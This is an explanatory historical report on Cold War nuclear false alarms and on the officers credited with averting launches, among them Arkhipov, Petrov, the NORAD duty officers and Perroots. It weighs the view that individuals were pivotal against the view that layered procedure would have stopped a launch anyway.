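# Human refusals that averted nuclear launch during false alarms and crises

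## From missile warning to launch order: how the decision was arranged

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to fire at short notice, and each built a network of satellites, radars and command posts to detect an attack by the other. Those networks sometimes produced false alarms. At other times, a crew mistook an opponent's harassment during a crisis for the start of a war. Some of these events could have led to the use of nuclear weapons.

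Popular accounts credit a few people with preventing nuclear launches. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, reportedly talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983, reported that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that collected and assessed missile warnings, produced false attack data. The American duty officers who also judged the warnings false are much less famous.

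Specialists disagree about what these people achieved. Some hold that individual officers prevented a nuclear war, some that procedure would have stopped a launch anyway, and some that the outcome owed much to luck. Much of the disagreement is about how many steps separated the officer from a launch, and what the person at each step had the power to do.

### Sensors, and the rule that two kinds must agree

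A missile's flight time limits the time available for warning and decision. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States. A missile from a submarine takes 15 minutes or less, according to *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study of the American command system for the Congressional Budget Office.

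By 1980, American officers would have had their first sign of a launch from three infrared satellites, which detected the heat of burning rocket motors from fixed positions some 21,000 nautical miles above the earth. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM. The ground radars for detecting ICBMs, in Greenland, Alaska and England, gave about 15 minutes because they could track a missile only after it had climbed into their beams. These warning times come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified government records.

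Both kinds of sensor can give false warnings. In October 1960 the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported them as a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, wrote early in the Nixon administration that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and that the satellites then in preparation might add one false alarm a year. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the American system, pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a detector insensitive enough to ignore every stray heat source might also miss a launch. Nautilus Institute (2026), summarising a current US Strategic Command instruction, describes a doctrine for regional warning that still accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time.

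To guard against false alarms, the Pentagon adopted dual phenomenology, the rule that a second kind of sensor should confirm a launch detected by the first. A hot spot in the atmosphere can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not follow a missile's path, so radar will not detect it. In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas judged the chance of two different kinds of system producing matching false alarms at once to be "infinitesimal".

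That estimate covers only errors in the sensors. In 1979 and 1980 the false data arose in NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, and officers recognized it as false because the sensors themselves showed no attack. The rule also requires waiting for the ICBM radars, which takes about half of the missile's flight time. Soviet designers planned the same two layers, but the Soviet Union never completed its radar network and could not follow the rule strictly. Podvig (1994), a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, observes that this made the Soviet Union rely more on its satellites.

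### Command posts and conference calls

Four American command posts received the warning data. NORAD assessed it. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center (NMCC), in the Pentagon, convened the conference calls. The fourth post, an alternate centre in Maryland, stood by to replace the NMCC. The satellites and the newer coastal radars, which watched for submarine missiles, sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its results. So for a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC had two displays to compare, one showing data straight from the sensors and the other showing data NORAD had processed.

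When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred at one of three levels. The lowest was the missile display conference, a call among duty officers. NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon centre opened the line, then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described this routine in 1985. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to protect the forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, there were thousands of display conferences and four threat assessment conferences. Hart and Goldwater reported that, as of October 1980, nobody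 had convened a missile attack conference.

One of those four calls came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon centre rang Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to report a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) includes his later account of wondering how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained. A coastal radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

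The presidential call took place only in exercises. On 6 October 1977, Carter became the first president to join a simulated missile attack conference, and he found more than 20 people on the line. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered him asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Afterwards the White House cut the number of participants, and Carter asked for a shorter checklist of options. The National Security Archive (2024), which published the surviving papers, thinks it likely that Carter "ordered" retaliation in the exercise, but the papers do not show whether he did so before or after the simulated warheads landed.

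### Who could do what

Some protective steps did not require the president's approval. SAC's duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines, and did so in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape, and because senior leaders would have to take many more steps before an attack. Unlike missiles, bombers can also turn back. Around 1960, planners at the National Security Council already doubted whether the United States should ever launch missiles based on a warning system alone.

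The president decided whether to use nuclear weapons. An order to use them went through the military commanders to the missile crews as a coded message, and the crews used the code to verify the sender's authority. They had no part in judging whether the attack was real. Hamre and colleagues note that the forces stood ready to carry out any message with the correct code and format. Nearly all the opportunity to question a warning therefore fell to people at the start of the chain, who monitored displays and did not control weapons.

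The time a president had to decide depended on the kind of attack. Analysts at the RAND research institute estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles, the mainstay of the American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of quick-launch plans, put the launch crew's part at three minutes at most, compared with 11 minutes in the McDonnell Douglas study. In an attack by ICBMs alone, the time left for a decision was about 20 minutes, one officer told a panel of government advisers in the early 1970s. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, assumed only three to seven minutes, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff at the time. If submarines fired first at Washington and the command posts, there might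 be no time to decide at all. A 1981 Pentagon study allowed three and a half minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the first strikes on the command system, and found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

The Soviet chain was similar. Satellite data went to Serpukhov-15, a centre south of Moscow where Petrov worked. The command posts of the missile-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above it, and the political leadership was above them. An officer at the centre could report whether an alarm seemed real, but could not order a launch.

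### Three launch postures

Whether a false warning can lead to a launch depends on how long a country plans to wait before firing. Under launch on warning, leaders fire when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. In this report, launch under attack means firing once the first detonations are confirmed, while some of the country's missiles survive. The slowest posture is retaliation after impact, or "riding out" the attack, in which leaders wait until it is over and fire whatever is left.

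American documents do not consistently distinguish "launch under attack" from "launch on warning." The Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" as firing after warning and before the first impact, which makes it the same as launch on warning. Blair told the National Security Archive that SAC also used the phrase for a delayed response that waited for confirmation of an attack.

A country that waits for detonations before launching will discover that a false alarm is false. An officer's reading of sensor data can therefore decide whether missiles are launched only if leaders are prepared to fire on that data alone. Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union was prepared to do so in 1983.

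The United States prepared to launch on warning without committing itself to doing so. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. On 1 October 1979 an option called launch under attack, which would fire only Minuteman missiles, was added to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan. That autumn Odom objected that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. Within weeks, NORAD's computers displayed a Soviet strike that did not exist. President Reagan later declared in a directive that the country would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch on warning.

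### Authority given in advance

Hamre and colleagues wrote in 1981 that only the president could release nuclear weapons, but there was a secret exception. Records in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) show that in May 1957 President Eisenhower approved guidelines for pre-delegation, which meant giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Instructions to the heads of SAC and of the Atlantic and European commands followed in late 1959. President Kennedy let these instructions stand, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in January 1961 that a subordinate out of touch with the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The instructions were in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

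Under the instructions, if Soviet forces had attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, SAC's commander was to order an attack on Soviet territory. A commander overseas facing a catastrophic defeat could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under assault, according to a 1964 summary by Bundy that the National Security Archive obtained. Burr (2001) relates in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower went over the drafts himself to keep anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower also resisted passing it further down, for example to the commander of an army in the field.

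The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* requires that a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" before a commander retaliates against the Soviet Union, so an alarm on a screen would not have been enough. It also prescribes a way to authenticate the attack, but censors have blacked out what the commander may then do. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation in some form lasted at least until the late 1980s.

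### A weapon outside the chain

Unlike crews who waited for a launch message, the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had to judge for themselves in October 1962 whether a war had begun. B-59 was a diesel-electric boat with one nuclear torpedo aboard, and it could not receive radio orders from Moscow while it stayed deep to evade American ships. The officers had no warning centre to assess the danger for them and had to judge it from the noise of explosions in the water. Whatever their standing orders said about permission, the men and equipment needed to fire the torpedo were on board.

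In the missile-warning chain, the people who saw the warning data, such as Petrov, did not control missiles, and the Minuteman crews who did had only a coded message to go by. Aboard B-59, the same few exhausted men had both the information and the weapons. One person's objection could therefore count for more there than at a warning centre with several command posts above it, though how much more depends on how close the captain came to giving the order.

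### What counts as a refusal

"Refusal" here means declining to take or pass on a step toward launch that a display, a rule or another officer called for. It need not mean disobeying a launch order, and no national leader gave a confirmed one in any of the episodes below. The American duty officers who judged the data false were doing the job their procedures gave them, whereas Petrov rejected a computer's warning and Arkhipov, if the accounts are right, opposed his captain.

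| Date | Place | Warning or provocation | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | Submarine B-59, in the Atlantic near Cuba | American ships hunted the submarine and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface | The captain, Valentin Savitsky; Arkhipov reportedly dissuaded him | Hours of pursuit; the dispute over the torpedo, minutes |
| 9 November 1979 | NORAD, Colorado, with the same data on screens at SAC and the NMCC | Test software put a simulated Soviet mass attack on the live displays | NORAD officers, after checking the sensors | About eight minutes to NORAD's assessment |
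| 3 June 1980 | SAC and the NMCC | A faulty circuit at NORAD filled messages with random numbers of incoming missiles | Duty officers at the command posts; NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat | Minutes to judge the data false; about half an hour in all |
| 6 June 1980 | SAC and the NMCC | The same fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it | Duty officers at the command posts | Minutes to judge the data false |
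| 26 September 1983 | Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow | The satellite system signalled five American missile launches | Petrov, who reported the alarm as false | Minutes |

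## The view that individual officers prevented nuclear war

The most popular explanation of why these episodes ended safely is that particular people refused to go along. In October 2002, at a conference in Havana for the fortieth anniversary of the missile crisis, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said, "The lesson from this is that a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world." Lloyd's *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis, Forum Is Told* also reported that Blanton was convinced by comparing the account of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, with newly released deck logs from the American destroyers, and by the fact that Arkhipov had not denied Orlov's account before he died. The deck logs can confirm that destroyers hunted the submarine, but not what the officers inside it said to one another, so the evidence for Arkhipov's role depends mostly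 on Orlov.

Later writers have repeated the claim with varying caution. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* makes it in the headline, though the article says the details are controversial. EA Forum's *Vasili Arkhipov*, an entry in an online effective altruism reference work, credits him with "likely averting a large-scale nuclear war" and cites a 2017 award from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov paused "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly" and that his decision "may have saved the world".

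Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, gave a reason to take such claims seriously when he wrote in a 2015 message to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that crews had received launch orders in error "a number of times to my knowledge". During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s, SAC sent an exercise launch order as a real one. In both cases the codes or message format failed verification, so the crews had a formal reason to disregard the order and did not need unusual judgment or courage to do so.

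### The argument in steps

The argument for the pivotal person goes like this:

1. A warning system or a commander pointed toward using nuclear weapons.
2. The arrangements at that moment left the decision, or much of it, to one person.
3. Another person in the same seat might well have gone ahead.
4. So that person was pivotal: without that choice the outcome would have been different, and the same system with a more compliant officer in the seat would have failed.

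The B-59 case fits these steps best in the version that *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba* took from Orlov in 2002. In that account, the submarine needed the approval of three officers aboard to fire its nuclear torpedo. Two wanted to fire, and the third refused. If that is right, one officer's vote decided the matter, and the second step needs no further argument. Peace News claims only that Arkhipov probably had an important part in changing the captain's mind. On that version, it is harder to call Arkhipov pivotal, since the captain might have calmed down without him.

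The third step, showing that a different officer would have acted differently, is always the hardest to support. Nobody can test this directly, so the usual evidence is indirect, such as rules that called for another action, colleagues who were panicking, or the officer's later account of being torn.

Supporters of this view conclude that the chain between a warning and a launch must include someone with the authority to refuse, not just to relay messages. That officer needs some information beyond the alarm itself, enough time to weigh it, and a position from which a refusal has an effect. The same argument can also support keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate use. If safety depended on who happened to be on duty, a government might prefer this policy because it would not require officers to be exceptional.

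### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

Two or three cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but writers have offered others. The most dramatic comes from John Bordne, an airman in a missile squadron on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents Bordne's account. Tovish worked for Mayors for Peace, a disarmament network, and had interviewed Bordne for three hours and read a chapter of his unpublished memoir.

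By this account, eight crews on the island controlled 32 Mace cruise missiles, each with a 1.1-megaton warhead about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Before dawn on 28 October 1962, a major at the operations centre radioed the routine mid-shift message. It normally ended in a code that did not match the crews' own. This time all three parts of the code matched, making it a valid launch order.

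Captain William Bassett, Bordne's launch officer, had doubts. Launch orders were supposed to come only at DEFCON 1, the highest alert level, and nobody had announced it. Three of his four missiles had targets outside the Soviet Union, which made no sense to the crew. If a Soviet attack had already begun, Okinawa should have felt it by then. Bassett asked the major to repeat the message, hoping he would notice a mistake, but the major read out the same code again.

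Meanwhile a lieutenant at another site, whose four targets were all in Russia, ordered his crew to launch. Bassett told a second officer there to send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he went ahead without proper authority. Bassett then telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level to DEFCON 1 or issue an order to stand down. The major sent the stand-down order.

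If all this happened, it is the best case for the view. The crews had a properly coded order and working weapons, and nobody above them had noticed the error. The lieutenant also provides evidence that the third step usually lacks, because he had the same order and chose to launch. But Bordne heard only Bassett's end of the telephone calls. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), a rebuttal written in January 2016, adds a more damaging point. Mindling, a veteran of the same type of missile, corresponded with Bordne in 2006 and 2007 while co-writing a history of the missile, and did not hear about the armed airmen then. The lieutenant's decision to launch, which would help the argument most, is therefore among the least secure details in the story.

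Little testimony supports Bordne's account. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), an earlier report for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, cites a second veteran who confirmed it anonymously. The colleagues Ota names remembered the fear of that week but had no direct knowledge of the order. In May 2015, Bordne appealed to other missile veterans to come forward (*Help with validating historical events*), but most of those who did contradicted him. Emails from that December in *Okinawa near nuclear launch* (Perkins and Tritten, 2015) show that men from Bordne's squadron had contacted the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* to call the story false. Four of the missile veterans its reporter interviewed said it could not have happened. The head of the veterans' association asked the members most likely to know, and none believed the story.

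Mindling also raises technical objections. He found no record that the air forces in the Pacific went to DEFCON 2 during the crisis, as Bordne said they did. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966, told him that crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets. In Bordne's account, however, the target list was one of the things that made Bassett suspicious. Bordne also said that Bassett opened one launch door a crack so that the crew could push it up by hand. Mindling calls that impossible because the door weighed 100 tons.

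These objections have limits. Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, and Mindling served in Germany. The head of the veterans' association remembered carrying pouches and launch keys, but with a different launch system. Mindling himself allows that something unusual may have happened on that shift and grown in Bordne's memory.

Documents could settle the matter, because Bordne said the Air Force held an inquiry and court-martialled the major. His search for records had found nothing by 2015, when the National Security Archive filed a request for them. Blair judged the story plausible. Daniel Ellsberg, a Defense Department consultant during the crisis who later wrote *The Doomsday Machine*, told the *Bulletin* it was urgent to find out whether it was true. Both were arguing for publication and investigation, and Tovish wrote that the account was "not definitively confirmed". Three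 days later, The Intercept left that caution out of its headline, *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015). A story with one named witness, whom most of the colleagues on record contradict, should not count as part of a pattern.

### Perroots and Able Archer 83

The case of Leonard Perroots is far better documented, but his decision was much further from a launch. In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. He described what he did in a memo, Perroots (1989), *End of Tour Report Addendum*.

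On 5 November Perroots read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied throughout the force. Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to the exercise. When Minter asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces, Perroots advised him to keep watching because the evidence was insufficient.

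American units in the exercise were already simulating a rise through the alert levels. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later reported that Moscow had considered the exercise good cover for a surprise attack. If real aircraft had gone on alert during it, Soviet commanders might have taken this as confirmation that an attack was coming, and each side might then have answered the other's preparations with more of its own.

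Perroots learned later that the Soviet alert had been more serious than he knew. An intercept report in December described "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" by a Soviet air army. A memo he wrote shortly before retiring led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House, to investigate. The board's secret 1990 report concluded that the United States might unwittingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*.

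Journalists and historians went further. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) credited "a single American officer" with stopping a possibly deadly escalation. Nate Jones, in a book that CounterPunch (2022) quotes, wrote that if Perroots had matched the Soviet alert, the scare "could conceivably have become a war".

There is dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared an attack at all. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) draws on Eastern bloc records and interviews. East Germany's defence minister briefed his leader on the exercise without alarm, and Czechoslovak intelligence wrote little more than a page about it. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone expected a strike. One explained that Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognize a real order. A 1984 American intelligence estimate had already argued that a country expecting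 war would have alerted more than a few air units.

The board had access to American intelligence files but interviewed only American and British officials. Miles is right that Soviet fears should be studied through Soviet sources, although generals may prefer to remember themselves as calm. His article also leaves out the December intercept report and the board's finding that Warsaw Pact helicopters had moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. Those movements suggest that some commanders took precautions seriously, but they do not show that political leaders were close to ordering an attack. Researchers have struggled to obtain the American records too. According to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*, the State Department printed Perroots's memo in its official history and later reissued the volume without it.

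Even if the danger was real, Perroots is an awkward example of a pivotal person, because Minter made the decision and Perroots advised him. Nobody had called for a higher alert, so this was barely a refusal in the sense used here, and many intelligence officers might also have answered "insufficient evidence". Perroots did not claim to have understood the situation. If he had known what he learned later, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." He was also unsure whether war had been "a possibility at all". His ignorance may have helped keep him calm, so the episode is poor evidence for the value of having a well-informed person in the chain.

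### What the view must prove

To show that an officer prevented a nuclear war, supporters of this view need a reliable record of what happened and three estimates: how likely a replacement was to go ahead, how likely the later checks were to fail, and how likely a first use of nuclear weapons was to grow into a general war. Suppose, for illustration, that the replacement would have gone ahead half the time, the later checks would have failed one time in ten, and a general war would have followed half the time. The refusal would then have removed a 2.5 percent chance of nuclear war. Removing such a risk would be an immense service, but it is not the same as having "saved the world".

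The cases differ most in how likely a later check was to stop a launch. B-59 may have had no later check at all, while Petrov's warning centre had several. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button" on the information Petrov had. If Podvig is right, the chance that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war is close to zero, however badly a replacement might have judged the alarm.

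The policy conclusion that people should keep the power to refuse a launch needs separate support. It requires that people with this power stop more mistaken launches than they cause, and still carry out real orders reliably. It does not require that any one officer was pivotal.

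## The view that procedure would have stopped a launch anyway

After the alerts of 1979 and 1980, American defence officials concluded instead that any system that watches for missiles around the clock will raise false alarms, so there should be several checks between an alarm and a launch. If one officer misreads a screen, a colleague at another command post, a general on the conference call or the president can still catch the mistake.

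This view contradicts two parts of the argument that one person was pivotal. It holds that a replacement with the same training and sensor readings would probably also have called the alarm false, and that if not, someone further along would have. Weiner (2023), a critic, describes a general belief that deterrence fails "safe", meaning that cooler heads prevail, technical safeguards work, and leaders lean toward not launching.

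### Harold Brown's reports to President Carter

Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the official account after the alert of 9 November 1979, when test software displayed a simulated Soviet attack on live screens. Colonel Odom sent Brown's report on within the White House with a cover memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

In Brown's account, NORAD's staff identified the false alarm by comparing the display with sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had registered no matching launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon centre, who received some sensor data directly, noticed mismatches within 60 seconds. Brown concluded that the systems had "worked as designed", and that the design put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". He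 also admitted several errors, including the launch of air defence fighters and of the president's emergency command plane. He told Carter that, to prevent a repeat, nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, was less reassured, and wrote that month that the "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and been told there was no money for one.

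The 1980 alerts had a different cause. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a secret Department of Defense memo of 7 June, Brown told Carter that three false warnings in two weeks had come from the same component at NORAD. He considered the situation "very serious", and the warnings had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. He remained confident that the safeguards would prevent irreversible action, because the boards that displayed the computer's output also displayed the sensor readings. Those readings were blank, he wrote, so duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

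Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested answering questions about the incidents by saying that the human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts" and that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. Brown also described sending bomber crews to their aircraft as a milder precaution than the airborne patrols with nuclear weapons that SAC had flown 15 to 20 years earlier.

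The two June memos differ in tone, probably because they had different purposes. In the first, Brown wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs with little publicity. The second gave others talking points. A handful of caught alarms is also too few to support the phrase "catch all." In July, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. He also reported that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark on the report.

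### The senators' verdict

In October 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater, a Democrat and a Republican, reached a similar conclusion from outside the Pentagon. They wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war that June. The electronics had produced wrong information, which people had evaluated correctly. Trained staff judged what the data meant at every step, and only they could direct a response.

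Air Force staff told the senators that they had dismissed the June warnings because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. Finding this suspicious took no rare insight or courage, which is the strongest reason to think that a replacement would have reached the same judgment.

The senators' figures also suggest that the procedure was good at screening out stray heat sources and test launches, but this is weak evidence about how it would handle a computer fault. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and only four events went as far as a threat assessment conference. Most of this work was sorting real physical events, such as the Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles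 in March 1980, which led to one of the four conferences. Faults in NORAD's own computers and communications were much rarer. NORAD spokesmen put them at two or three a year, and nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with erroneous data. They also asked whether any checklist could cover every situation. They wrote that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to rely on the "collective judgment" of the people running the system.

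### Trained staff and careful leaders

This view credits people as trained parts of a system. Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, praised the command-centre staff of 3 June for performing well and "in accordance with established directions". Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, by contrast, credits individuals who saved the day "often in disobedience of protocol". Brzezinski's description fits the American duty officers better, because assessing doubtful data was their job.

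Following procedure could also prolong an alarm. On 3 June the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference although every command post already believed the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), calls that explanation "way too generous". He thinks the officers kept following their checklists because the checklists didn't cover a display that nobody trusted, and he concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything.

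The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) offers the broadest defence in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, which reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He places them between "not-so-close" and "very distant" and rejects luck as the explanation. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible and careful. If so many people in different posts behaved prudently, one should expect prudence from whoever is on duty.

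Tertrais's argument, unlike Brown's, depends more on how people behave than on how many checks there are. It can therefore be applied to the submarine B-59, which had no command post above it to catch an error. A sceptic about B-59 has to argue that the captain would not have fired, and the historian Sergey Radchenko has doubted that he came as close to firing as the popular story claims. The layers of checks matter again at Petrov's warning centre. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the alarm would probably have been recognized as false whatever Petrov reported. Tertrais's argument is weakest in allowing for "rare exceptions", because one careless person in the wrong place could be enough to cause a launch unless someone else is there to stop them.

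Defenders of American land-based missiles still use the 1980 findings. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence consultant Peter Huessy relies on the senators to call claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He adds that American forces can absorb an attack before responding, so a president never has to fire on a warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* makes the same point about the president's options and cites Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, who said that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing". Both are right that a president can wait, but this does not settle whether a president who believed the warning would do so.

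### Why the layers must fail separately

Several checks give more protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a false alarm has to get past the officers at NORAD, the officers at SAC, and the senior people on the conference call, and that each group misses one false alarm in ten (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, the chance that all three groups miss the same alarm is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000.

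Now suppose that one alarm in 20 comes with a shared fault, such as corrupted data that reaches all three layers, and that this fault misleads all of them half the time. One alarm in 40, or 2.5 percent, then gets through because of the shared fault. Alarms without the fault still get through at a rate of about one in 1,000. The total is about 2.6 percent, 26 times the earlier rate.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper about protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the case of two barriers. For three, the same reasoning gives

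P = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

where c is the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer at once, and each q is the chance that one layer fails for reasons of its own. In the example, c is 0.025 and each q is 0.1. Once the q's are small, c accounts for nearly all of the risk, and improving the individual layers hardly helps.

| Arrangement | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing one in ten | 0.1% |
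| The same layers with the shared fault | 2.6% |
| The shared fault, but each layer otherwise misses only one in 100 | 2.5% |
| The shared fault, plus a fourth layer that it cannot affect and that misses one in ten | 0.26% |

A tester who checked each layer alone could easily overlook the shared fault, because each layer would miss about 12 percent of false alarms instead of 10.

### The evidence that they do

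The collider paper recommends building protections that measure different physical quantities and use different technologies, signal paths and power sources. Dual phenomenology, which paired infrared with radar, met the first two conditions. For submarine missiles, the direct feeds to SAC and the Pentagon also supplied a separate signal path.

The false alarm of November 1979 is the best evidence that this separation worked. The simulated attack appeared on screens at several command posts at once, the kind of shared fault described in the example, and the direct sensor data revealed the error within a minute. In June 1980 the faulty component corrupted messages to three posts, but the sensors again showed no attack. Brown could reasonably say that the most important check had been independent both times.

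The repairs made that summer show that other checks had been weaker. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers that their equipment was sending to everyone else. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, without first comparing NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to recognize the error, but it failed to stop a recurrence on 6 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command posts kept a voice line open so that they could compare displays.

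In all of these alerts the sensors showed no launches, which made the false data easy to reject. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the alerts might have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had been under way at the same time, or if relations with Moscow had been more tense. During a test, the sensors would have detected real launches, making the false data harder to dismiss. A crisis could also have made officers at every post more willing to believe the warning, which separate wiring would not prevent.

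There is less evidence that the people were independent of one another. Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who decide whether the country is under attack to remain separate from those who decide how to respond. Everyone they consulted agreed, but they found "little or no formal study" of the question. Podvig points out that the American procedures all started from the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Officers who share that assumption may make the same mistake even when they work in different buildings.

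In the mid-1970s, a Soviet malfunction sent a mistaken order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. Podvig reports that only one centre obeyed and the others recognized the error. The incident offers some encouragement about human judgment, but it weakens the case for trusting procedure, because the centres that recognized the error had departed from the standard procedure. The order also concerned readiness, not launch.

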